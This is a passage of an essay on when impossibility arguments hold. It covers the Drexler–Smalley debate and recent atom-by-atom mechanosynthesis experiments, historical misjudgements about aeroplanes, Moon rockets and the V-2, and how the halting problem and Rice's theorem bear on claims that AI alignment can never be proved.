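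A short list of reactions might still be enough. Ribosomes, the machines that make proteins in cells, use a single kind of reaction to join twenty kinds of amino acid into nearly every protein in the body. Drexler needs only one set of reactions that can build stiff machinery, whereas Smalley's "never" has to hold for every set that anyone might find. Smalley also overreached at the end, when he took Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as a sign that Drexler privately agreed with him.

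### Soft machines in water

Cells contain rotary motors, pumps and assembly lines, so molecular machinery is possible. The physicist Richard Jones accepts this argument and credits Drexler with making it first. But at a debate in Nottingham in August 2005, he argued that cells do not prove that Drexler's kind of machine is possible (recorded in Scott, Jones and Moriarty 2005, *Nanotechnology*).

The machines in cells are floppy, and they work in warm water whose molecules constantly knock them about. Newton's *F* = *ma* is little use for predicting their motion. Jones replaces it with a form of the Langevin equation,

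*F* = *γv* + *ξ*(*t*),

in which *γ* is a coefficient of friction, *v* is the velocity and *ξ*(*t*) is a random push that changes from moment to moment. Mass has dropped out, because friction stops everything almost at once. A ball the size of a large protein, 10 nanometres across, moves at about 4 metres a second when the water knocks it. If the knocking stopped, it would coast about 0.03 nanometres, which is less than the width of an atom.

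Cells make use of random molecular motion. In a muscle, collisions with water make the protein change shape. Jones puts the efficiency of ATP synthase, the rotary enzyme that makes a cell's fuel, at more than 95 percent. Drexler would instead use materials so stiff that random motion hardly affects them. The fact that soft machines work by using this motion is therefore no evidence that a stiff machine, which has to resist it, would work.

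John Storrs Hall, chief scientist of a company that designed molecular machinery, replied that cats and dogs have no wheels but bacteria have propellers, drive shafts and electric motors. He thought this suggested that the laws of physics favour mechanical engineering at the smallest scale. He also showed a simulated bearing that turned about a billion times a second and met almost no resistance once up to speed. The simulation supports Drexler's claim that the finished part would turn, but it starts with every atom already in place.

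Jones limited his argument to machines at room temperature with water around them. The inside of Drexler's factory is a vacuum, and the water would be at the entrance, where raw materials come in. In the same debate, David Forrest, who headed the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, described a design for this entrance. The design, which existed only as a diagram, was a wheel with pockets that fit only the wanted molecule. The wheel would turn to carry each molecule from the liquid to a conveyor.

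Jones disputes the evidence for stiff molecular machines without claiming that they are impossible. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, on his blog Soft Machines, he writes that Drexler's proposals do not obviously break any physical law. If the example of the cell doesn't carry over to stiff machines, the case for them rests on Drexler's calculations, and Jones says that many vital components of the design are "black boxes", with a function but no worked-out mechanism. A design with a missing part doesn't prove that the machine can be built, just as a sorting method with a missing step doesn't prove how many comparisons are enough.

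### The missing path

Jones's other objection is that nobody knows how to get from present tools to the first such machine. A better calculation of how the finished factory would work does not answer this, because it does not show how to build that first machine.

Drexler outlined a path to Smalley in which chemists would first use self-assembling molecules in solution to build simple machines. These would give some control over where reactions happen, which chemists would use to build better machines, and so on. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle preferred to start with hard, diamond-like materials and the tip of a microscope. Jones pointed out that the advocates disagreed about the route and that nobody had explained how soft machines would produce hard ones.

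The physicist Philip Moriarty was blunter in a comment on Jones's post. He wrote that fifteen years after physicists first positioned single atoms, nobody had demonstrated even one of the mechanosynthetic steps in *Nanosystems*, and he knew of no group that was trying. Freitas and Merkle thought somebody had to plan the effort. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, they write that scientists sometimes discover a new property of matter by accident, but no engineer has ever developed a Saturn V rocket that way. They wanted the American government to pay, since private investors seldom look more than three to five years ahead.

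Hanson's objection is also about what is reachable. On Overcoming Bias, he compares Drexler's account of a sudden change to a story in which a helicopter picks up some hikers and sets them down in a distant valley. Some arithmetic shows why the change might look sudden. Drexler's molecular arm has about 4 million atoms. A microscope that placed two atoms a minute, nonstop and without error, would take almost four years to build one. But an arm that placed a million atoms a second could assemble another in four seconds, if something else supplied its parts, power and instructions. Starting from one arm, 53 doublings would produce the 5 × 10¹⁵ that a factory needs. Anyone who counts from the first arm will therefore expect a revolution within days. Hanson is asking about the time before the first arm, which doesn't depend on how fast arms double. One of his readers replied that machine intelligence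 could shorten the wait, but supporting that claim would require a separate forecast about AI.

Jones adds that the goal may not be worth the effort. He expects the largest benefits of nanotechnology in computing, energy and medicine, where the strength of diamond matters less, and he thinks softer methods will produce those benefits sooner.

### The review of 2006

Both of Drexler's letters called for an independent review, and one soon followed. As part of a review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates federal nanotechnology research, Congress had asked the National Academies to judge whether molecular self-assembly could be used to manufacture materials and devices. After a workshop with experts in February 2005, a National Research Council committee gave its answer in *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of *A Matter of Size*. The chapter treated ordinary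 self-assembly separately from the kind of manufacturing Drexler had in mind.

The committee did not judge whether systems of Drexler's kind were possible or impossible. It accepted that theorists could calculate what such systems might do, but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions they could carry out or their error rates, speed or energy efficiency. It also could not say which line of research was most likely to lead to such systems.

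Drexler could reply that he claims only a lower bound on what physics allows. That answers the objection about the choice of research path but not the one about the error rate, because a factory that makes too many errors produces nothing, and the lower bound would then be wrong too.

The committee asked for experiments that would connect the abstract models to something measurable, without prescribing a particular reaction. It wanted researchers to identify a few basic steps on which the long-term goal depends, and to carry out proof-of-principle studies that would be useful even if the factory were never built. It also recommended funding investigators who could produce such demonstrations.

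### Moving atoms one at a time

The main instrument for this work is the scanning tunnelling microscope. It holds a sharp tip so close to a surface that electrons cross the gap, and it maps the surface by measuring the current. In 1990 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer reported using one to drag 35 xenon atoms across a nickel surface to spell "IBM". Xenon hardly bonds to anything, so they positioned the atoms without forming chemical bonds. In 1999 Hyojune Lee and Wilson Ho formed a bond by picking up a carbon monoxide molecule, carrying it to an iron atom and releasing it there. Forrest offered this as proof that positional assembly works, but Lee and Ho used an electric current to pick up and release the molecule, while Drexler's tools are supposed to work by motion alone.

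Japanese researchers moved single atoms without an electric current by using an atomic force microscope, which measures the force between its tip and the surface. In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues used the tip to press single silicon atoms out of a surface and put atoms back into the holes. In 2008 Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues swapped tin and silicon atoms between tip and surface at room temperature. Such experiments depend on the few atoms at the very end of the tip, which researchers usually can't see and often change by accident.

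CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, got around this by swapping the roles of tip and sample. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) describe a silicon probe with a flat, clean end tens of nanometres wide. They scan it over a surface dotted with tall molecules. Each molecule acts as a tip that images the probe's end and can then react with it. The experimenters know the molecule's structure because chemists made it, and they can see the probe's structure.

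The molecule is a small cage of carbon atoms with one germanium atom in it. It stands on three legs and carries a pair of carbon atoms on top, under a cap of iodine. A voltage removes the cap and leaves a very reactive carbon end. The experimenters then set the voltage to zero, push the two sides together, pull back and take a picture. If nothing has changed, they push 50 picometres further, about half the width of a hydrogen atom, and take another picture.

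At first they only removed hydrogen atoms from the probe. Barrera and colleagues calculated that a barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts blocks the transfer at larger separations and disappears once the molecule is close enough. At 4.4 kelvins, a reaction with a barrier that high would in practice never happen by itself, so their success is good evidence that the pushing causes the transfer.

Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, went on to add carbon. This time they used a voltage to remove two hydrogen atoms from a chosen spot, then pressed a pair of carbon atoms into the gap. They also added a second pair to the first to make a chain of four. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, worked on bare silicon with no hydrogen, where the same tool sometimes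 left its carbon behind and sometimes tore out a silicon atom.

| Year | Operation | Surface | Temperature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Dragging xenon atoms | Nickel | 4 K | 35 atoms in a pattern |
| 1999 | Bonding carbon monoxide to iron | Silver | 13 K | Repeatable |
| 2003 | Pressing silicon atoms out and putting atoms back | Silicon | 78 K | Single cases |
| 2008 | Swapping tin and silicon atoms | Tin on silicon | Room temperature | A small pattern |
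| 2025 | Removing a hydrogen atom | Hydrogen-covered silicon | 4.4 K | 27 of 28 |
| 2026 | Adding a carbon pair at a prepared spot | Hydrogen-covered silicon | 4 K | 184 of 197 |
| 2026 | Adding a carbon pair to an earlier one | Hydrogen-covered silicon | 4 K | 72 of 81 |
| 2026 | Adding a carbon pair without preparation | Bare silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 |
| 2026 | Removing a silicon atom with a modified tool | Bare silicon | 4 K | 63 of 63 |
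| 2026 | The same | Bare silicon | 77 K | 100 of 100 |

### What the experiments settle

If the company's results hold up, Smalley's "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems are not fundamental. A single tool, with no other arms around it, placed a pair of carbon atoms where the experimenters wanted it and released it in more than nine out of ten attempts. Cowie and colleagues placed nine pairs in an X, and the pairs stayed in place for days to weeks.

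The results support Smalley's more general point that a reaction depends on all the atoms around it. The same tool succeeded 93 percent of the time on a prepared spot and 54 percent on bare silicon. Moriarty had warned that surfaces rearrange when disturbed, and Blue and colleagues saw this even at 4 kelvins. When they removed two silicon atoms from neighbouring rows, the remaining atoms paired up in a new position. With the original tool on bare silicon, they could aim for a particular structure for only about five operations in a row.

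Drexler had said that an engineer who gets the wrong product should change the conditions, and the company did so by replacing the tool's germanium atom with carbon and shortening its legs. The new tool always removed a silicon atom and never left its carbon behind. The list of reliable operations is still short, but it now includes adding carbon to silicon, adding carbon to carbon, and removing hydrogen or silicon.

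These results also show how far to trust the calculations. In the first tool, the carbon pair has to break away from the germanium while staying bonded to the silicon. Cowie and colleagues calculated bond strengths of 5.20 electronvolts for the germanium and 5.14 for the silicon. By those figures the silicon bond should break first, but the germanium bond broke nearly every time. A difference of 0.06 electronvolts is too small for such a calculation to predict which bond will break. In the modified tool, the carbon pair's bond to the cage is calculated to be about 0.3 electronvolts stronger than its bond to silicon, and the pair stayed on the tool in all 163 trials, as the chemists had expected. This fits Drexler's advice to leave wide margins and trust only the predictions that have them.

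All the results of 2025 and 2026 come from one company, which has filed patents and hopes to sell the technology. Its scientists identify the products by comparing pictures with simulations, and Blue and colleagues share their data only on request. Freitas and Merkle, the main advocates of the direct route, co-wrote all three papers reporting on its success. No independent laboratory has yet repeated the work. The Canadian government and a company that prints banknotes funded the research.

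### What is still only calculated

Nobody has built diamond this way. In 2006 Jingping Peng, Freitas, Merkle and colleagues simulated a tool that places carbon pairs on a diamond surface. In the simulation, a germanium-based version worked at both 80 and 300 kelvins, while a silicon version worked only at 80. Two years later Freitas and Merkle published calculations for a set of nine tools that could build diamond and make and recharge one another. The company's microscope uses each molecule only once, but a factory would have to recharge its tools millions of times.

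Soft machines have also progressed. In 2013 David Leigh's group in Manchester reported a ring-shaped molecule that travels along a thread and joins three amino acids in order. It works in warm solvent and takes about 12 hours to add each amino acid. Analysis of the product found the intended sequence. By comparison, a bacterial ribosome at body temperature adds more than ten amino acids a second, with about one error in several thousand. In 2018 Enzo Kopperger and colleagues in Munich used electric fields to swing a 25-nanometre DNA arm between chosen positions in milliseconds. The arm works in water at ordinary temperatures, but it positions its load only to within nanometres, and building a stiff framework atom by atom requires precision of about a tenth of a nanometre. None of these soft machines has built a hard one, so the gap that Jones pointed out in Drexler's route remains.

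The cold also makes the company's task easier than Drexler's. How far a tool wobbles depends on its temperature divided by its stiffness, so a tool at 4 kelvins needs only about 1/75 of the stiffness it would need at room temperature. Drexler's arm needed about 41 newtons per metre to hold its position at room temperature, but would need only about 0.5 at 4 kelvins. Cowie and colleagues list the sideways flexibility of their tool as one possible reason it took a hydrogen atom by mistake in 9 of 351 attempts. The results at 77 kelvins are encouraging, but a tool at that temperature still needs only a quarter of the stiffness required at room temperature. Sugimoto's swaps show that purely mechanical operations can work at room temperature, but they do not test a molecular arm, because a microscope holds its tip far more rigidly than a chain of molecules would.

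Reliability is even further from what a factory needs. If each step succeeds 93 percent of the time, a structure of nine carbon pairs will be built correctly on about 54 percent of first attempts, and one of a hundred pairs on about one in a thousand. Correcting errors would help a great deal, and Blue and colleagues have made a start by picking up a stray silicon atom that one operation had left on the surface. Without correction, a part with a million carbon atoms (500,000 pairs) would be perfect half the time only if fewer than about 1.4 operations in a million failed. Success in 100 out of 100 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3 percent. Showing that fewer than one operation in a million fails would take about 3 million successes in a row, too many for a microscope that stops to take a picture after every push.

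## Does the failure of known designs show that none can work?

Smalley had good reasons to think that a robot with a separate arm for every atom would fail, but Drexler had never proposed one. Engineering arguments for impossibility often go wrong this way. Someone calculates correctly that one design fails and concludes that every design will. Simon Newcomb made this mistake about the aeroplane, J. W. Campbell about the Moon rocket and, by most accounts, Frederick Lindemann about the V-2 missile.

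### Newcomb's flying machine

In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), the American astronomer Simon Newcomb pointed out that doubling every length in a flying machine increases its weight eightfold but its wing area only fourfold. This favors small machines, so Newcomb expected the first successful one to be built by a watchmaker and to be able to carry nothing heavier than an insect.

He repeated the argument in an essay that Today in Science History dates to 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew. In the essay, which he included in his book *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, he imagined a machine that fits in a watch case and carries one button. Suppose the machine weighs half as much as the button, so that its wings hold up 1.5 button-weights. At double the size they hold up 6 and the machine weighs 4, which leaves room for two buttons. At triple the size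 the wings hold up 13.5 and the machine weighs 13.5, so it carries nothing. In general, if the original weighs *M* and carries *P*, a copy *s* times as long carries

*s*²(*M* + *P*) − *s*³*M*,

which falls to zero when *s* = 1 + *P*/*M*.

This is correct for copies of the same shape that fly at the same speed. But lift grows with the square of the speed, so a machine of twice the length can stay up by flying 41 percent faster. Newcomb wrote that a surface ten feet square could carry a man at a few hundred feet a second, but he objected that such a machine could not slow down to land without falling. Otto Lilienthal, who died in a crash in 1896, had already landed gliders in Germany many hundreds of times by tilting the wings up to slow down near the ground.

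The law does limit some flyers. For a fixed shape, each doubling of length raises the power needed per kilogram by 41 percent and doubles the stress in the frame. A bird whose muscles give a fixed power per kilogram therefore has a maximum size, but an aeroplane designer can use a better engine or a different frame. A loaded Boeing 747 weighs more than 1,000 times as much as the Wrights' first aeroplane with its pilot, but has only about 11 times the wing area.

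Newcomb thought a flying machine would need a new metal. A sheet of it 20 metres square and a millimetre thick would have to be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton. Aluminium nearly met this weight limit in 1901, since a sheet of that size weighs 1.08 tonnes, but the sheet would sag. The Wrights got stiffness from the shape of the frame, with two cloth-covered wings held apart by wooden struts and braced with wire.

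Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that a designer could escape the scaling law by changing the model, in effect combining many small machines. Newcomb agreed, and wrote that his law compared only "two machines of different sizes on the same model throughout". He reasonably asked how anyone would combine the forces of so many machines. But his calculations do not support his claim, at the end of the essay, to have shown that "no possible combination" of known materials, machines and forces could carry people long distances through the air.

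Newcomb had also overlooked an unmanned steam-powered model, built by Samuel Langley and weighing about 11 kilograms, that flew roughly a kilometre in 1896. Researchers who followed Newcomb's advice would have spent the next few years building clockwork insects. In *Chanute Experiments*, the engineer Octave Chanute instead advised testing full-sized machines with a person aboard, because models seldom fly the same way twice.

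### Campbell's Moon rocket

In "Rocket Flight to the Moon" (*Philosophical Magazine*, January 1941), J. W. Campbell, an astronomer at the University of Alberta, calculated that carrying one pound to the Moon and back would take a million tons at lift-off. Clarke retells the paper in a chapter of *Profiles of the Future* (1962), which appears online as Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017). He put the true figure, for the fuels of 1962, at roughly one ton. Apollo 11 weighed about 2,900 tonnes at lift-off and brought back a capsule of about 5 tonnes, or about a quarter of a ton per pound.

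Clarke found no mistake in the mathematics but blamed two of Campbell's assumptions: a route that wasted energy, and an acceleration so low that the rocket would burn most of its fuel working against gravity near the Earth. Arsov (2015) quotes a passage explaining the alternative, which is to give a spacecraft its speed quickly and let it coast.

The cost of a slow start is easy to work out for a rocket that climbs straight up under constant gravity *g*. If its net acceleration is *a*, it takes a time *V*/*a* to reach speed *V*, and gravity takes away *g* in every second of that time. The engine therefore has to supply *V*(*a* + *g*)/*a*. Clarke's 1945 paper on satellites, as quoted in *Numbers in the appendix of Arthur C. Clarke's 1945 classic paper*, takes a final speed of 10 kilometres per second and an exhaust speed of 3.3. With those figures the rocket equation gives:

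| Net upward acceleration | Speed the engine must supply | Starting mass per kilogram left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No gravity to fight | 10 km/s | 21 kg |
| 3*g* | 13.3 km/s | 57 kg |
| 1*g* | 20 km/s | 430 kg |
| ½*g* | 30 km/s | 8,900 kg |
| ¼*g* | 50 km/s | 3.8 million kg |

Real rockets lose less than this because they soon tilt sideways, but the table shows how sensitive the answer is. Ignoring the weight of tanks and engines, a million tons per pound corresponds to a total speed change of 21.5 times the exhaust speed, and one ton per pound to 7.7 times. Overestimating the speed change by a factor of 2.8 was enough to make the rocket a million times too heavy. Campbell was in effect setting a ceiling on performance, so his assumptions should have been generous.

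Supporters of spaceflight had done similar calculations. Long (2013) describes the British Interplanetary Society's design for a lunar ship, which needed a total speed change of more than 16 kilometres per second, over four times the best exhaust speed its designers expected. A single-stage ship would have had to be at least 99 percent propellant. The society agreed with its critics that such a ship was hopeless, and planned one that would drop its motors as they burned out.

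A. W. Bickerton had made a cruder mistake in 1926. He calculated that escaping the Earth takes 15,180 calories per gram, while nitroglycerine supplies fewer than 1,500, and concluded that the explosive could not escape even if it carried nothing. But the fuel doesn't have to escape. As Clarke points out, a rocket can burn many grams near the Earth to send one gram away.

### Lindemann and the V-2

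Lindemann, later Lord Cherwell, was Winston Churchill's scientific adviser. At a meeting in the Cabinet War Room on 29 June 1943, he ridiculed evidence that Germany had a rocket base at Peenemünde, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site. By the same account, he considered liquid fuel unmanageable and believed a solid-fuel rocket would need several stages and launch sites too large to hide. The account is a later, popular one and gives no figures, but British rockets of the time suggest how he could have reached that view.

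Hitting a target 200 miles away takes a speed change of about 2.2 kilometres per second, including losses. Britain's 3-inch anti-aircraft rocket weighed 54 pounds, less than 13 pounds of it cordite, a solid fuel. Much of the rest was steel, because solid fuel burns inside its container, which has to withstand the pressure. Suppose a larger motor could be 30 percent cordite, with exhaust at 2 kilometres per second. A three-stage rocket would not reach the required speed, even with no warhead. Five stages could carry a warhead that fast, but the rocket would weigh more than 200 tons for each ton of warhead.

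The real V-2 weighed about 13 tonnes and had one stage. Perring, in *The German V2 Rocket Bomb*, describes a warhead of about 2,150 pounds, pumps, and two tanks of about 150 cubic feet each, one for alcohol mixed with water and one for liquid oxygen. Tanks of that size hold about 8.5 tonnes, two-thirds of the rocket's weight. The pumps forced the liquids into a small combustion chamber, so only the chamber and its plumbing had to withstand high pressure, and the tanks could be thin. *Airplanes and Rockets* gives the thrust as 27 tons for 71 seconds, which implies an exhaust speed of about 2.1 kilometres per second. That is hardly faster than cordite's, so the Germans had gained far more from light tanks than from a better fuel.

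Duncan Sandys, who led the British investigation, reasoned more carefully. In a report of 26 August 1943, Sandys (1943) wrote that a range of 200 miles was "by no means impossible" if the Germans had a new fuel with a very high energy content. That range did not require such a fuel, but stating the condition told his readers what to look for. *Lost In Space* recounts that on 7 September 1944 he announced that the Battle of London was over and wrongly discounted the danger from rockets. The first V-2 to hit London landed the next evening.

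Solid fuel also improved after cordite. The American Polaris missile of 1960 used a rubbery fuel that burned from the centre outwards and so protected the case from the heat. The missile weighed about as much as a V-2 and had more than five times the range, though with a lighter warhead.

### Failures of nerve and of imagination

Clarke divides mistaken claims of impossibility into two kinds. In one, a failure of nerve, the critic has all the relevant facts but cannot accept what they imply. Tsiolkovsky and Goddard had published the principles of spaceflight long before Campbell wrote, so he could have found his mistake by reading their work.

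In a failure of imagination, the critic reasons well from the known facts but does not allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered. Clarke gives examples in a chapter that appears as Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017). In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars. Within decades, astronomers were determining it from the spectrum of starlight. Ernest Rutherford ridiculed the idea of harnessing the energy of the atom. He died in 1937, and the first chain reaction ran five years later. Neither man could have found the missing fact in the published literature, so they could have avoided the error only by claiming less, for example that no known method would work.

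Newcomb did make a more limited claim, but he was still wrong. He said that a great discovery, perhaps a way of controlling gravity, might make flight possible. Clarke therefore attributes his error to a failure of nerve rather than a lack of imagination, since the means of flight were already available.

Clarke himself claims too much when he writes that people will achieve anything theoretically possible if they want it enough. No failure could refute this, because he could always say that they hadn't wanted it enough. He also proposes, half in jest, that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is "very probably wrong". This is a claim about frequency, but he does not count the times such scientists were right.

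### Doubters who were right

Stories of refuted sceptics cannot alone show how often sceptics are wrong, because writers collect them after the event. Twenty such stories could come from 1,000 projects that experts dismissed, in which case the experts were right 98 percent of the time, or from 25, in which case they were usually wrong. *The Impossible Flying Machine*, on a website about an eighteenth-century perpetual-motion wheel, retells Newcomb's mistake, but that mistake is not evidence against the second law of thermodynamics.

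Newcomb was right about other things in the same two essays. In 1901 he mocked an attempt, paid for by Congress, to make rain in Texas with explosives. Explosions do not bring moist air to a dry region, and the experimenters never showed that they had produced rain. In 1903 he dismissed the idea of a balloon that would float because it had a vacuum inside, saying that no known substance would withstand the air pressure. The Jesuit priest Francesco Lana de Terzi had proposed this idea in 1670, using copper spheres.

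The calculation bears him out for a simple hollow ball. To float, a ball of radius *R*, with a wall of thickness *t* and density *ρ*, must weigh less than the air it displaces, so

*t*/*R* < *ρ*ₐ/3*ρ*,

where *ρ*ₐ is the density of air. A thin ball buckles under an outside pressure of about 1.2*E*(*t*/*R*)², where *E* is the stiffness of the material. An aluminium ball light enough to float would crumple at about 2 percent of atmospheric pressure, and a diamond one at less than 20 percent. Only the ratio *t*/*R* matters, so a larger ball does no better. Akhmeteli and Gavrilin have since calculated that a wall with a light honeycomb between two thin skins could hold, but nobody has built such a balloon.

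VentureStar, a spaceplane that Lockheed Martin planned with NASA in the 1990s, was meant to reach orbit in a single stage. Its hydrogen fuel performed just well enough to avoid the limit calculated earlier for a single-stage rocket. With exhaust at 4.4 kilometres per second, 11.8 percent of the lift-off mass can reach orbit. If the structure makes up 10 percent of the lift-off mass excluding payload, the payload can be 2 percent of the total lift-off mass. At 12 percent, the vehicle can carry no payload. Sceptical engineers warned that new vehicles nearly always gain weight during development. In 1999 a lightweight hydrogen tank for the half-scale test craft failed on the ground, and NASA ended the project in 2001, after it and Lockheed Martin had spent about $1.3 billion. Single-stage flight to orbit may still be possible, but the sceptics were right that this design had almost no margin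 for added weight.

### What may the designer change?

A reader can test such a calculation before the dispute is settled by listing everything the calculation holds fixed and asking which of those things a designer could change.

| Project | What the calculation holds fixed | May a designer change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's aeroplane | Shape and speed | Yes |
| Campbell's Moon rocket | Route and acceleration | Yes |
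| Lindemann's V-2 | Solid fuel in a heavy case | Yes |
| Vacuum balloon | A uniform wall, known materials, the weight and pressure of air | The wall, but not the air |
| VentureStar | One stage, chemical fuel, weight of structure | The weight slightly, the rest only by abandoning the plan |
| Gamgee's ammonia engine | The second law of thermodynamics | No |

The next step is to repeat the calculation with the most favourable value of everything the designer is free to change. If the project still fails, the conclusion is only as strong as the assumptions that remain fixed. If it no longer fails, the question is open again, but somebody still has to produce a working design, as the honeycomb balloon shows. The test cannot detect a failure of imagination, because people cannot list assumptions they don't know they are making.

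Newcomb did half of this. He stated what his law held fixed, but he never repeated the calculation for a different model.

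## Does undecidability in general prevent proof in a particular case?

Some arguments about computer programs start from a theorem that no single method can check every program, and conclude that nobody can prove anything important about a particular one. This is the opposite of Newcomb's mistake, which was to apply a law for flying machines of one shape to all flying machines. The best-known theorem of this kind concerns the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run for ever. The problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every program and input. Several recent papers argue from this that nobody can prove an AI system safe.

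### The halting problem

The proof goes back to a paper that Alan Turing wrote in 1936. Suppose someone offers a checker H, a program that takes the text of any program and an input for it, and always answers correctly either "halts" or "runs for ever". Anyone who has H can write another program, D, which works as follows:

1. D takes the text of a program *p* as its input.
2. It uses H to find out whether *p* halts when given its own text.
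3. If the answer is "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "runs for ever", D stops.

When D runs on its own text, it loops forever if H outputs "halts" and halts if H outputs "runs forever". H is wrong in both cases, so no such checker exists.

Like the lower bound on sorting, the proof covers even checkers that nobody has invented. But D is made out of H. A different checker might be right about D and wrong about some other program. The theorem therefore has the form

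for every checker H, there is a program on which H fails,

and not

there is a program on which every checker fails.

The second statement is false. For one program and one input, the right answer is either "halts" or "runs for ever", so a checker that always gives that answer is correct in this case. But such a checker gives nobody a reason to believe its answer, and people who ask whether a program halts usually want a proof.

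Undecidability puts some limit on proofs about single programs. Suppose a fixed set of true axioms could prove non-termination for every program that runs for ever. A computer could then settle any case by running the program while searching for such a proof, since one of the two would eventually finish. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so every fixed set of true axioms must fail to do this for some programs. One example is a program that searches for a contradiction in standard set theory and stops if it finds one. If set theory is consistent, the program runs for ever, but by Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem set theory cannot prove this, although a stronger set of axioms can.

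### Rice's theorem

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to nearly all other properties of what programs compute. His theorem covers any property that depends only on a program's output for each input, including whether there is any output. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property. The theorem doesn't cover whether a program has at most 100 lines, which depends on how the code is written and can be checked by counting.

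The proof is a reduction, which shows that solving one problem would also solve another. Call a program leaky if there is some input for which it prints the owner's password, and suppose that a checker L can tell whether any given program is leaky. For any program A and input *i*, we can write a new program T that ignores its own input, runs A on *i* without printing anything, and then prints the password. T is leaky if A halts on *i*, but not if A runs for ever, because T then never reaches the step that prints the password. We could therefore use L to find out whether A halts on *i*. No algorithm can do that for every A and *i*, so L cannot exist.

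The same construction works for any other property in the theorem's scope. If programs that never stop lack the property, the second step of T should copy a program that has it. If they have the property, the second step should copy a program that lacks it. Either way, a checker for the property would solve the halting problem.

A checker can avoid mistakes if it is allowed to answer "don't know". Many programming languages use such a checker. Their compilers reject every program that might confuse a number with a piece of text, along with some harmless programs that only look as if they might.

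### Proofs about particular programs

*Are Impossibility Proofs Possible?* points out that any program whose only loops have fixed bounds must halt. For example, a loop that adds up the numbers from 1 to 10 stops after ten passes. Other loops take more thought, such as Euclid's method for finding the largest common divisor of two numbers. It replaces the pair (*a*, *b*) with *b* and the remainder when *a* is divided by *b*, until the second number is 0. Starting from 48 and 18, it gives (18, 12), (12, 6) and (6, 0), so the answer is 6. The number of passes depends on the input, but the remainder is always a whole number smaller than *b*, so the second number falls on every pass and must eventually reach 0.

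Automatic termination provers search for a quantity that behaves like this. Byron Cook and colleagues at Microsoft built one called Terminator to find Windows device drivers that could hang the computer, and its successor T2 has proved that certain driver routines always return. These provers sometimes fail. Nobody has proved, for instance, that the following loop always stops: halve the number if it is even, triple it and add 1 if it is odd, and stop at 1. Turing's theorem is no reason to think this question about a single program has no solution.

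People have also proved much larger programs correct. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof about seL4, an operating system's kernel, or central part, written in about 8,700 lines of C. They proved that the code always behaves as its formal specification requires, which also means that every call to the kernel returns. They designed the kernel and the proof together and avoided features of C that are hard to reason about. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines, took roughly 20 person-years and uncovered 144 defects that earlier testing had missed. The proof checker Isabelle confirmed every step.

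The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly code worked correctly. In 2013 Thomas Sewell and colleagues removed the assumption about the compiler by proving that the machine code matched the C. The assumption about hardware remains. A separate proof shows that seL4 stops information from leaking between programs through the memory it manages. That proof does not cover leaks through timing, such as those used by the Spectre attacks, published in 2018, which extract secrets from small timing differences.

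CompCert, a C compiler developed by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, comes with a proof that the machine code it produces does what the source program does. The proof covers every source program whose behaviour the rules of C define, so it is about one program, the compiler, and infinitely many inputs. It assumes that the formal descriptions of C and of the processor are correct. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested eleven compilers on random programs and found errors in all of them. After about six years of processor time testing CompCert, they had found errors only in parts that the proof did not cover.

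### The claim that alignment is undecidable

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, survey dozens of theorems and conjectures and recommend Rice's theorem for finding limits on AI. From the theorem they derive a limit, which they call unverifiability, on checking software and the behaviour of intelligent agents. They conclude that proofs of complete safety "cannot ever be obtained", although probabilistic guarantees can.

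Their first reason is that deduction has limits. But Rice's theorem rules out only a checker that works for all programs, and the proofs of seL4 and CompCert show that proofs about particular programs are still possible. Their second reason is that nobody knows the axioms of the physical world. This is a better argument, and it applies to seL4 as much as to AI, since a proof about a program on a model of a processor can fail on a real processor. But it would hold even if an algorithm could answer every question about programs, so it doesn't depend on undecidability.

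Stating a claim in terms of probability does not avoid Rice's theorem either. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, defines general AI relative to a set of tasks, how often each occurs and a resource budget. On this definition, a claim that a system succeeds with at least a given probability is a claim about its behaviour. Majumdar argues, along the lines of Rice's theorem, that no algorithm can certify general AI correctly in every case. Tests can still provide good statistical evidence about a particular system, which the theorem does not rule out.

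Some papers state the conclusion more strongly. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) claims that computers are inherently unable to predict the outcome of their algorithms before running them. But some ordinary compilers recognise a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to *n* and replace it with the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which gives the result without running the loop. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave undecidably. This is partly true, because if a system can carry out any program that a user describes, no algorithm can predict for every request whether it will finish. But the same is true of a computer running seL4, which can run any program that fits in memory, and the kernel's guarantees hold whatever those programs do.

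Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) are more careful about this in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They suppose that a judge already exists, a function *J*(*i*, *o*) that returns "true" if *o* is an acceptable output for the input *i*, and ask whether a given model always satisfies the judge. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can answer this for an arbitrary model. They stress the word "arbitrary", and conclude that designers should build systems to be provably aligned from the start instead of trying to check them afterwards.

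### Building from proved parts

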